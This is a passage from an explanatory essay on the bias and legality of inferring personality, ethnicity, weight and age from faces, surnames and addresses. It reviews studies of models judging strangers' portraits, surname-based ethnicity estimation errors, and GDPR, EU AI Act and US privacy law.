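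Some columns in these tables contain guesses. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025) studies the body measurements of fashion models from 2000 to 2024. About a third of the records had no self-reported ethnicity, and slightly more had no self-reported gender, so the researchers inferred these from names and photographs. For models who had stated their gender, the guesses closely matched their answers (F1 score of 0.95).

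### Stereotypes, proxies and averages

Suppose a developer has a table of 3,000 actors with personality votes and weights, and heavier actors get lower votes for conscientiousness. The voters may just believe that heavy people are lazy, in which case a model trained on their votes will learn that stereotype.

The model may also use weight as a proxy, because a wide face is easier to detect in a portrait than conscientiousness. If wide faces tend to have low votes in the training data, a network can reduce its errors by scoring them lower. Deleting the weight column doesn't prevent this, because weight is still partly visible in the face.

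Even a true group difference is weak evidence about one person. Suppose heavier people scored 0.3 standard deviations lower on conscientiousness questionnaires, on average. If one heavier and one lighter person were picked at random, the heavier one would still be more conscientious 42% of the time. Describing a heavy man as careless on this basis assigns him his group's average, and the same description would apply to every other man of his weight.

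### StylisticBias

In *StylisticBias* (2026), Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues measured which visible traits affect how general-purpose models judge strangers. An image generator produced 500 head-and-shoulders portraits of people who don't exist, in three age groups, two genders, five ethnic groups and three builds. A second program edited each portrait in about 50 ways, changing one attribute at a time, such as glasses, acne or clothing. The team used 15,726 of the resulting 25,000 or so pictures for the test.

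Six models then chose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, and wealthy or poor. They answered each question 12 times per picture, with the options in different orders.

Kolli and colleagues used a measure they call *variation strength* for age, build, ethnicity and gender. For each question, they calculated the share of times a model chose the favourable description for each group. They took the standard deviation of these shares across the groups, then averaged it over all 25 questions. The result is 0 if a model treats all groups alike, and can't exceed 0.5.

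| Trait | Groups | Variation strength | Gap between the most and least favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 0.075 | 16–18 points |
| Body type | 3 | 0.069 | 15–17 points |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.038 | 8–12 points |
| Gender | 2 | 0.030 | 6 points |

The last column converts the averages into percentage points. With two groups, the gap between them is exactly twice the standard deviation, while with more groups it depends on where the middle ones lie. For example, if the models called one gender competent, honest and so on 60% of the time, they would call the other gender those things about 66% of the time. The gap between the most and least favoured age groups is almost three times as large as the gender gap.

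The measure doesn't show which group gets more favourable answers, but Kolli and colleagues report that elderly and obese faces got less favourable ones. The comparison with ethnicity is also a little uneven, because "thin" and "obese" are opposite ends of a scale, unlike "Asian" and "European".

A larger problem is that the four figures compare different portraits rather than edited versions of the same one. No edit made the same person older or heavier. If the image generator gives its "elderly" or "obese" people a wearier expression, the models may be responding to the expression instead of age or weight. The edit most closely related to age, turning the same person's hair grey, raised the share of favourable answers by only about one percentage point.

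All six models were also fairly small and open, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and their results differed a lot. Variation strength for age was 0.109 in Pixtral but 0.040 in InternVL3. These figures can't be applied to the large commercial models, though those models also judged people by their faces in Lehr and colleagues' experiments.

Clothing edits had the largest effects. Smart casual clothes raised favourable answers by 17 points for elderly people and 8 for young people. Business clothes raised them by 17 points for obese people and 9 for thin people. Kolli and colleagues suggest that good clothes can partly offset the bias against heavier people. But groups that start with fewer favourable answers have more room to gain, which could also explain why worn-out clothes lowered favourable answers more for thin people. The clothing pictures also showed the whole body, unlike the portraits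 they were compared with, so some of the effect may come from the change in framing.

The edits changed judgements of style and wealth the most and hardly changed judgements of honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. Appearance may therefore affect inferences about income more than inferences about character.

### Birth year

A birth year can affect a personality label through the person's age, their generation or the date of the photograph. Suppose an invented actor, Tomas Reuvik, was born in 1950, and a training set has pictures of him from 1980 and 2020. The votes on his personality cover his whole career, so his face at 30 and his face at 70 get the same label, even if he became more reliable in between.

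Other actors of his generation also appear in old pictures with film grain, faded colours and period haircuts. If voters see that generation as formal, a network may learn to associate film grain with formality. It could give a high formality score to a 25-year-old who has put a vintage filter on her portrait.

More data help with this only up to a point, because the three quantities are tied together:

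age in the photo = year of the photo − year of birth

A trait score that rises by 0.01 for each year of age fits the data as well as one that rises by 0.01 for each calendar year and falls by 0.01 for each later birth year, because age is the calendar year minus the birth year. Age and date still change together when a researcher compares old and new pictures of one person, and birth year and date change together when the comparison is between people of the same age in different decades. To separate the effects of age, date and birth year, a researcher has to assume something about one of them, for example that a questionnaire measures the same thing in every decade.

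A known birth year helps to date an undated picture. Ilse Varnholt was born in 1983. If software estimates that she is 36 in her staff portrait, the photographer probably took it around 2019, and any trait the employer infers from it in 2026 is based on a picture about seven years old. The accuracy of the age estimate depends on the person. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* reports average errors of 2.75 years for white men and 4.54 years for Black women in a collection of prisoners' photographs. Most people in that collection were men, which may partly explain the difference.

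### Region

Region is a problem mainly because the people in the data and the people who label them come from few places. Kachur and colleagues' volunteers were Russian-speaking, and most people in one of GlanceFace's picture collections are American or British actors. The questionnaires also work less well in some parts of the world.

Suppose 15 of the 3,000 actors in the developer's table come from one small country. Their average score on a trait is uncertain by 1/√15, or about 0.26 standard deviations, even if every vote is accurate. One famous comedian and one famous recluse can shift that average noticeably. A model trained on the table may associate the country with being reserved because two or three of its actors played reserved characters.

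A birthplace is also a poor guide to where someone grew up. Voters may know the birthplace and let it influence their labels. If they think northerners are cool and read in an encyclopaedia that an actor was born in the north, their votes will reflect that belief, and a later comparison of labels by birthplace will seem to confirm it.

### Ethnicity from a surname and an address

When nobody has recorded a person's ethnicity, American researchers and companies often estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

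P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(group | place)

The first factor on the right is the share of people in an ethnic group who have the surname, and the second is the group's share of the neighbourhood's population. Both come from the US census. The software multiplies them for every group and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Calvin Ashdown, an invented Black voter, has a surname shared by 3 in 1,000 Black people and 2 in 1,000 white people. If he lives in a neighbourhood that is 70% Black and 30% white, multiplying each group's share by its surname rate gives 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 and 0.30 × 2 = 0.6, so his estimated probability of being Black is 2.1/2.7, or 78%. If he moves to a neighbourhood that is 10% Black and 90% white, the products become 0.3 and 1.8, and the estimate drops to 14%. His surname is more common among Black people, but not by enough to outweigh the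 second neighbourhood's makeup.

The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within each group, for example that Black people called Ashdown are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way as other Black people. It also relies on census lists that omit many rare surnames of minority groups.

In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) compared such estimates with the ethnicity that voters in two states had reported. Their estimates also used each voter's political party.

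| Stated ethnicity | Wrongly classified, Florida | Wrongly classified, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 15% | 24% |
| Black | 34% | 34% |
| Asian | 48% | 34% |
| All voters | 15% | 15% |

The overall error rate of 15% looks low partly because most voters are white. Labeling every voter in North Carolina white would give an error rate of only 29%. In both states, the method mislabels under 1% of non-Asian voters as Asian, but it misses a third to a half of Asian voters.

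Errors for Black voters also rose with neighbourhood income. The method misclassified about half of Black voters in neighbourhoods with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the richest neighbourhoods. Argyle and Barber added a second model that accounts for income and other characteristics. In North Carolina, it cut the error for Black voters from 34% to 27%, but raised it slightly for white and Asian voters.

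Changing surname at marriage can also cause errors. Suppose an Asian American woman, Hana Orisawa, lives in a neighbourhood that is 5% Asian and 85% white. Her surname belongs to 4 in 1,000 Asian people but 1 in 100,000 white people, so, leaving other groups aside, the formula gives a 96% probability that she is Asian. If she marries and takes a surname that belongs to 1 in 10,000 white people and 1 in a million Asian people, the formula gives a probability below 0.1%.

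Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured this effect among more than 38 million voters in six states, using a version of the method that also considers first names. It correctly classified 65% of Asian men but 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. The difference was about one point for white voters, and the method was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men. Old voter files from North Carolina show how much the surname matters. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared their new one, the method correctly classified 11% using their current surname and 51% using their earlier one. Married surnames don't explain the whole difference, though, because excluding women who share a surname with a partner of another race only halved the gap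 between Asian men and women, to about five points.

In Lebanon, a wife keeps her surname, but the state moves her registration to her husband's home district. A program that estimates religious sect from name and place correctly classified 29% of women registered under another sect and 89% of other women. Using the name alone raised accuracy for the first group to 52%, because the registered place was misleading. A profile that lists such a woman's registered district as her home region would be wrong for the same reason.

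### When the errors don't cancel

It would be convenient if such mistakes averaged out over large groups. Dasanaike shows why they don't. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of Asian women are Democrats, and weights each woman by her estimated probability of being Asian. Married surnames then shift the answer by

bias = m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ)δ / [m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aₒ]

Here m is the share of Asian women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The average estimated probability of being Asian is aₘ for these women and aₒ for other Asian women, and δ is how much more Democratic the other women are. Dasanaike puts m at 13%. With invented values of 0.1 for aₘ, 0.6 for aₒ and 15 percentage points for δ, the bias is 1.6 points, which happens to equal Dasanaike's prediction for the three states that record party membership.

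The two groups of women differ in their politics, so neither δ nor the bias is zero. Among those registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of Asian women with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. The method drops many of the women with white partners, so Asian women as a whole look more Democratic than they are. Even with a newer statistical correction, the estimated gap between Asian women's and men's party preferences was 9.4 points, compared with 5.2 based on their own statements.

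Errors in inferred ethnicity matter for fairness checks because a company can't compare how its software treats ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes estimates based on LinkedIn members' surnames and addresses, and says the method still needs refining for these members. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%. An audit can therefore greatly understate or overstate the real gap.

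Language models have the same problem. Casoria and Romano cite a study in which models with web access guessed the demographics of X users from their usernames. The guesses were systematically biased when little information was available.

### Weight estimated from a face

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Doctors call a BMI of 25 to 30 overweight and anything above that obese. Software can estimate BMI from a portrait because fat changes the shape of the face, which gives the method a physical basis that personality scores lack.

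The estimates are still rough. Manichand and colleagues trained a model on photographs that 25,353 people had taken during a weight-loss programme, each time also sending a picture of their scales. The average error was 2.56 BMI points when the whole body was visible and 3.66 points, or about 10 kilograms, when only the face was. They hope such models can help doctors in video consultations, or in emergencies when a drug's dose depends on the patient's weight and the patient can't say what it is. But they warn that even the smaller error can put an overweight person in the obese category, or the reverse. On another research team's photographs, the full-body model's error rose from 8% to 13% of the person's BMI.

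In *An Examination of Bias of Facial Analysis based BMI Prediction Models*, Siddiqui, Rattani and colleagues (2022) trained five networks on equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The table shows the average results. Its last three columns give the share of people in each weight category whom the networks classified correctly.

| Group | Average error, BMI points | Normal | Overweight | Obese |
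|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 3.53 | 73% | 49% | 63% |
| White men | 3.74 | 73% | 47% | 66% |
| Black women | 3.77 | 69% | 31% | 74% |
| White women | 4.44 | 70% | 42% | 60% |

(The paper prints 55% for overweight Black men. One of the five figures behind that average repeats the number next to it and doesn't fit the same network's overall accuracy. The figure that does fit brings the average down to 49%.)

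The group the software treats worst depends on the measure of fairness, so two auditors who each published a different measure could reach different conclusions. White women had the largest average error, 4.44 BMI points, or about 13 kilograms for a woman 1.70 metres tall. Among overweight people, the networks were least accurate for Black women, doing slightly worse than a random choice among the three weight categories, but Black women were the easiest group to recognise among obese people.

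Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the white women's result to face shape. The ratio of face width to height was 20% larger in obese Black men than in other Black men, but only 6% larger in obese white women than in other white women. Some of the difference between groups could also come from mixing mugshots with other portraits. MORPH-II had 3,322 pictures of obese Black men but only 169 of obese white women, so the team had to add pictures from other collections.

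If Ilse is of normal weight, software like this has roughly a 70% chance of classifying her correctly. A user may then infer something about her health. High BMI is associated with heart disease, diabetes and some cancers, but these associations describe risk across many people. A "diabetes risk" entry in Ilse's file would apply a group average to a weight estimate that could easily be 13 kilograms off.

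Better photographs do not always improve on estimates from demographic data. *Beyond BMI* (2026) tests a method that estimates body composition from smartphone photographs. Among 140 people, its average error in body fat was 2.2 percentage points, with 1.8 for men and 2.4 for women. It was 2.9 for Black participants, but there were only 11 of them. The method also estimated the ratio of fat around the organs to fat under the skin. For women in the larger of two test groups, estimates from demographic data alone had a smaller error (0.067) than estimates from the photographs (0.078). The photographs gave more accurate estimates for men in that group and for both sexes in the smaller group.

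### A small penalty in a hiring test

A bias too small to notice in any one report can still change who gets an interview. Suppose a firm scores 1,000 lighter and 1,000 heavier applicants for conscientiousness, and the two groups are equally conscientious. The scores are based on labels that are too low for heavier people by an assumed 0.3 standard deviations. With a bias of that size, a lighter applicant would outrank an equally conscientious heavier one only 58% of the time if the scores were otherwise random.

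The firm invites everyone above a threshold that 20% of lighter applicants pass. On a bell curve, that threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the lighter group's average. The heavier group's average is 0.30 standard deviations lower, so the threshold is 1.14 above it, and 12.7% of heavier applicants pass. The firm invites 200 lighter applicants and 127 heavier ones.

Dividing one rate by the other gives 0.63. A rule of thumb in US hiring, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers normally apply it to sex and ethnicity, so here it serves only as a yardstick. A penalty of about 0.15 would be enough to reach the limit. The ratio also depends on how selective the firm is:

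| Lighter applicants invited | Heavier applicants invited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |

A photo model trained on these labels could make the gap much larger, because weight is easier to see than conscientiousness. If the model reproduced the whole penalty but little else in the labels, its scores might vary within each group by only 0.3 of the labels' standard deviation. The penalty would then equal one standard deviation of the model's scores, and at a threshold that 20% of lighter applicants pass, only 3.3% of heavier ones would. This is an extreme case, because real models estimate weight too poorly to reproduce the whole penalty. But a model that detects little of the trait itself will tend to rely on whatever visible differences are associated with higher labels.

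American regulators are losing interest in such ratios. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission would no longer pursue cases about practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. In October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

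### Adjusting for weight

The obvious fix is to add 0.3 to every heavier applicant's score. The firm then invites 20% of each group, so the ratio of invitation rates is 1. Researchers make a similar adjustment to test whether a face adds any information beyond demographics, as Kosinski and colleagues did for politics.

The repair requires knowing who is heavier. Suppose the firm can only guess from photographs, and the guesses are right for 80% of people in each group. Some people labelled heavier are actually lighter, so the average penalty the software can detect shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18. Adding 0.18 to the score of everyone labelled heavier helps most heavier applicants a little, but also gives a fifth of lighter applicants an undeserved bonus. The ratio rises only from 0.63 to about 0.75, still below four-fifths.

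An average correction can also hide differences within the group. If the actual penalty is 0.1 for heavier men and 0.5 for heavier women, and the two groups are the same size, a correction of 0.3 is too large for the men and too small for the women. The firm invites 26% of the heavier men and 15% of the heavier women. The combined rate is about 20%, so the problem doesn't show up in an audit by weight alone. Kolli and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with multiple piercings, which made the models' judgements slightly less favourable for men and slightly more favourable for women. Averaged over everyone, the effect was close to zero.

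The adjustment doesn't make any individual score more accurate either. If the scores correlated at 0.24 with conscientiousness among heavier applicants before, they still do. Most of the 200 heavier applicants who get an interview are not among the 200 most conscientious, and Guenzel and colleagues' objection to screening people by face within a group applies to the 800 who don't get one.

Whether the firm should adjust at all depends on where the 0.3 came from, which can't be determined from the selection ratio. If the two groups are equally conscientious, adding 0.3 removes a prejudice. But if the labels were accurate and the groups really differed by 0.3, the original threshold picked every applicant who was conscientious enough, 200 lighter and 127 heavier, and the adjustment would add 73 heavier applicants who fell short. The selection rates would be equal, but the same score would no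 longer indicate the same level of conscientiousness in both groups. To find out which case applies, the firm would need a measure of conscientiousness that doesn't come from people looking at the applicants, such as a questionnaire or work record, and with that measure it would have little use for the photographs.

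## Consent and the law

Ilse Varnholt let her employer put her portrait on its website so that customers could see who runs the warehouse. Nobody asked her whether software could use the portrait to rate her conscientiousness. The rating didn't exist when she agreed, so she couldn't have weighed its effects.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent to publish a picture covers only its publication. Even if Ilse had signed a form allowing "any analysis", her consent would hardly have been informed, because nobody could have told her what later software would infer. Consent from employees who worry about their jobs may also not be freely given.

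Kachur and colleagues trained a personality model on photographs of volunteers who had consented. The finished model can be applied to anyone's face, including the faces of people who never consented, so refusing to take part in the study would not protect a person from being labelled.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity applies to Ilse's public portrait as it does to her race results. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Each setting has norms for all five. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor breaks the norm because the recipient and terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

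Ilse's portrait was supposed to show customers what she looks like. Scoring it gives a stranger a claim about her character, on terms she never heard about.

In Nissenbaum's theory, a new practice that breaks a norm can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Software that recognised a genetic disorder in a patient's photograph might meet that condition in a hospital. The purpose of hiring is to choose suitable people fairly, and a score that correlates with conscientiousness at 0.2 or 0.3 does little to serve that purpose.

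The theory is harder to apply where the norms are unsettled. Film fans have long argued about what actors are really like, so a vote on Tomas Reuvik's personality type probably fits the norms of a fan site. But using that vote to train hiring software moves it into a different context, and neither Reuvik nor the fans who voted had a say in that.

### Solove's inference problem

Most privacy laws rely on notice and consent. A company says what data it collects, and people decide whether to accept. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) argues that inference defeats this model. Its main example is the retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins to infer which customers were pregnant. The customers knew they were telling Target what they had bought, but didn't know that this also revealed information about their health.

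Many laws give stricter protection to listed types of sensitive data, but according to Solove, inference also undermines these lists because ordinary data can reveal the same information. A company that may not ask about religion can still infer it from someone's address and purchases if the law ignores inferences. But if the law covers all data that could reveal religion, addresses and purchases become sensitive too, and it is hard to exclude any other data.

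Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Solove writes that researchers correctly inferred people's party from Facebook likes 85% of the time and their race 95% of the time. Those figures match the AUCs in Kosinski's 2013 study, which measure how often the software could tell which of two people was in which group, given, for example, one Democrat and one Republican. That is easier than naming one person's party.

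Legal lists of sensitive data are still inadequate even if inferences are less accurate. A legislator would have to decide how accurate a guess must be before it counts as sensitive, and a high threshold would leave out the people whom software misjudges most often.

Solove calls individual control over data "a complete farce" in these conditions. That goes a little too far, because a company can promise not to make certain inferences, and customers can hold it to that. But such a promise helps only people who deal with the company, and Ilse has no relationship with a stranger who downloads her portrait.

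### The case for free use

There is a serious case for letting people draw conclusions about others from public information without asking them. Everyone does it, and a rule against it would restrict thought and speech as well as software. Journalists compare politicians' declared incomes with their houses, and a corrupt official would not consent to that. Research can also suffer if it includes only people who agree to take part. Argyle and Barber needed public records on everyone to show that software mislabels Black and Asian voters. Kosinski and Wang make the related argument that people need to know what their photographs can reveal.

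American courts give this view a lot of weight. In 2016 California passed a law that let actors have their ages removed from subscription casting websites, to protect them from age discrimination. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2020 because it restricted the publication of true facts.

European courts are more willing to distinguish between looking up one record and publishing all of them. Finland lets anyone ask about another person's taxable income. A publisher copied these records, printed the details of 1.2 million people and offered them by text message. The Finnish authorities stopped it, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that doing so did not violate the publisher's freedom of expression. A minister's income may matter to public debate, but that does not justify publishing the incomes of a million private citizens.

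The arguments for research have a similar limit. Argyle and Barber needed individual records to calculate error rates, but they could do this without publishing a list of voters' names and guessed ethnicities. A personality label also isn't a true fact in the way that an actor's age is.

### What people think of facial analysis

In *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) asked 346 people about software that infers eight attributes from a portrait. Four were about appearance (gender, emotional expression, skin colour and glasses) and four about character (intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability). Half the scenarios involved choosing an advertisement and half involved choosing a job applicant. Participants rated each inference from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree) and explained their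 answers.

| Group | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 122 students and researchers with AI knowledge | 3.90 | 4.54 |
| 122 American laypeople | 3.88 | 4.54 |
| 102 European undergraduates | 4.06 | 4.71 |

People objected more to these inferences in hiring than in advertising. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the title's "tend to oppose" fits the hiring result better than the advertising one. The averages also combine inferences about glasses with inferences about trustworthiness, so they don't show how people felt about each.

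In the hiring scenario, 57% of the reasons American laypeople gave about character inferences were that a portrait is not good enough evidence, compared with 38% for the AI-trained group. Another 16% of the laypeople's reasons were that the trait was relevant to the job. One layperson wrote that intelligence "would give a hint" of how applicants would perform. Intelligence does give such a hint, but the software would provide only a guess about an applicant's intelligence.

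The ratings of people with and without AI training did not differ significantly. With only about 60 people per group in each scenario, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. None of the samples represents the general public, and Ullstein and colleagues collected all the answers before ChatGPT appeared.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, interviewed 17 Chinese users of AI models about what the models could infer from social media videos. Fourteen mentioned location, and one was "dumbfounded" when a model identified the street from a photo of a pigeon. Eight feared that strangers could identify or expose them, and others worried about wrong inferences. Many blurred parts of their pictures but doubted that this would work against advanced models. Participants were more willing to share information when they kept control over it and got something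 useful in return. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but some people see being judged wrongly, as well as being found out, as a privacy harm.

### Profiling and special category data

The GDPR calls it profiling when software uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Goldenfein stresses that the evaluation is enough, even if no decision follows. A conscientiousness score for Ilse is therefore profiling before her employer does anything with it. Whoever produces it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that her interests don't outweigh.

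Article 9 sets stricter rules for special category data, prohibiting its processing unless an exception applies. The category covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not include personality. An ordinary photograph is not automatically special category data, even though it shows skin colour and perhaps a wheelchair.

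The prohibition covers data "revealing" some of these attributes, and the EU's Court of Justice has read that word broadly. Case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, concerned the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania who refused to file a declaration of interests. An anti-corruption law required officials to name their spouse or partner in the declaration, parts of which were published online. A partner's name is not sensitive by itself, but together with the official's name it can show whether someone is gay. The Court therefore held that publishing it counts as processing special category data.

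That deduction is fairly reliable, unlike most inferences from a face. Two later judgments suggest that the law covers weaker inferences too. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the Court said the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it held that an order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer (C-21/23). By that logic, the thyroid tablets in Ilse's kitchen reveal health data even though they might belong to her aunt.

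The Court has chosen the broad side of Solove's dilemma, and the limits of that choice are unclear. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, and a face can suggest weight. The Court has not said how probable an inference has to be, or whether data counts as sensitive when a company could make the inference but doesn't.

One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The person must have done so deliberately, so a newspaper's report about someone's illness doesn't qualify. The activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but the Court held in 2024 that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to choose his advertisements (C-446/21). It seems to follow that a man who posts a portrait of himself has made his face public, but not a sexual orientation that software infers from it. Even where the exception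 applies, whoever uses the data still needs a legal basis and must treat the person fairly.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act regulates what people build and use. According to Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the bans but don't bind the courts. Each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

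The most relevant ban covers sorting individuals by their biometric data (biometric categorisation) to infer their race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission gives the example of software that infers social media users' politics from their photos in order to send them political messages. The ban doesn't cover inferences from clothes, crosses or social media activity. It therefore applies to a program that infers a woman's religion from the shape of her face but not to one that infers it from her headscarf, even though the inference from the headscarf is more likely to be right.

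This ban does not cover personality. The guidelines describe the list as "a limited number of sensitive characteristics", and personality is not on it. The omission looks deliberate, because recital 16 of the Act mentions personality traits as something that biometric categorisation can target.

| Attribute inferred from a face | Special category under the GDPR | Banned by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
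| Politics, religion, union membership | Yes | Yes |
| Race, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Health | Yes | No |
| Emotion, at work or in hiring | No | Yes, by a separate ban |
| Personality | No | No |

Together, the fourth and fifth rows mean that an employer may not use software to judge from an applicant's face whether she is enthusiastic today, but may use it to judge whether she is an enthusiastic person. This is odd because a smile is at least some evidence of a passing emotion, while the evidence for reading a lasting trait from a face is weaker.

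Personality scoring in recruitment still counts as high-risk, like other systems for evaluating applicants, so the supplier will have to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. The ban on social scoring could also apply. It covers scores based on inferred personality characteristics if they lead to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated setting. The guidelines give the example of a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. But the law refers to evaluation over a period of time, so a score from a single portrait may not qualify, and the guidelines allow lawful employee evaluations for a specific purpose.

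The EU AI Act's ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess the risk of someone committing an offence "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. It would almost certainly cover software that flags future criminals by their faces. The word "solely" leaves room for systems that also use other evidence, and the Act allows software to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies police systems of these two kinds as high-risk instead of banning them.

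The law also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Face search engines rely on databases built this way. The ban doesn't cover someone who downloads portraits of 3,000 chosen actors, because that search is targeted and a training set for personality labels is not a recognition database.

### What the digital omnibus changed

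In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI is now law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It leaves the bans described above unchanged and adds two more, one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and one on those that produce realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that both took effect on 2 December.

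The EU AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until then, a company can sell software that scores applicants' personalities from their faces without meeting those rules, though the GDPR already applies.

The regulation also makes fairness checks easier, though it doesn't require them. The new Article 4a lets companies process special category data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias, if other data won't do. They must protect the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A firm could then compare how its software treats ethnic groups by using the ethnicity applicants report instead of guessing it from their surnames.

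The part of the omnibus on the GDPR is still a proposal. A leaked draft would have limited the stricter protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, which would have undone much of the ruling on partners' names. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission dropped this change from the final version. According to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had also dropped proposed changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research and to the structure of the rules on automated decisions.

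The Council of the EU agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the current definition of personal data and would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with new safeguards. A note from the Council of the EU explains that the Commission had proposed a training exception for developers who end up with special category data without aiming to use it. That might help the maker of a general image model whose training pictures happen to show wheelchairs, but not a developer who sets out to infer disability. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, and on 17 November Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes as planned.

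### Illinois and the Grok suit

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend largely on the state. Illinois has the strictest law on face scans, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, a private company or individual must tell that person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue without proving harm. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same company count as one violation.

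In October 2026 an Illinois resident, Cesar Padilla, brought a class action over SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that Padilla had uploaded selfies and asked for new images, including a professional headshot. The complaint alleges that Grok captured and kept faceprints from the selfies without written consent. No court has ruled on the allegations.

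The suit shows that agreeing to upload a picture is different from agreeing to a scan. The Illinois law also has little to do with inference. It regulates the measurement of the face and excludes photographs themselves, as well as descriptions of height and weight. If a company had a valid release for the scan, the law would not stop it from inferring that Padilla is disagreeable. Nor would the law cover a person who typed the same judgement after looking at the selfie, because no scan would be involved.

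Companies can also argue that the numbers they compute from a face don't identify anyone. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted this argument from Meta, which had computed temporary "face signatures" of people who were not on Facebook. The argument would be harder to make for a personality model built on a face recognition network, because the network's face embeddings are designed to tell people apart.

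### Public information and inferences in other states

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and most of these laws exclude publicly available information. Virginia's law, a model for many others, exempts government records and information that a company reasonably believes is lawfully available through widely distributed media or from the person concerned. It would probably exempt Ilse's directorship, race results and portrait.

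It is less clear whether the exemption extends to conclusions drawn from public facts. Colorado's rules partly address this by covering "sensitive data inferences", which include a company's conclusions about someone's religion, health or sexual orientation, but again not personality.

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, psychological trends, abilities or attitudes. A personality label fits that description closely. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose such inferences on request, even those drawn from public sources, but can keep the algorithms that produced them secret.

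Californians can also ask a company to correct inaccurate information. The ordinary right to deletion is weaker because it covers only data the company collected from the person, not a profile assembled from other people's web pages.

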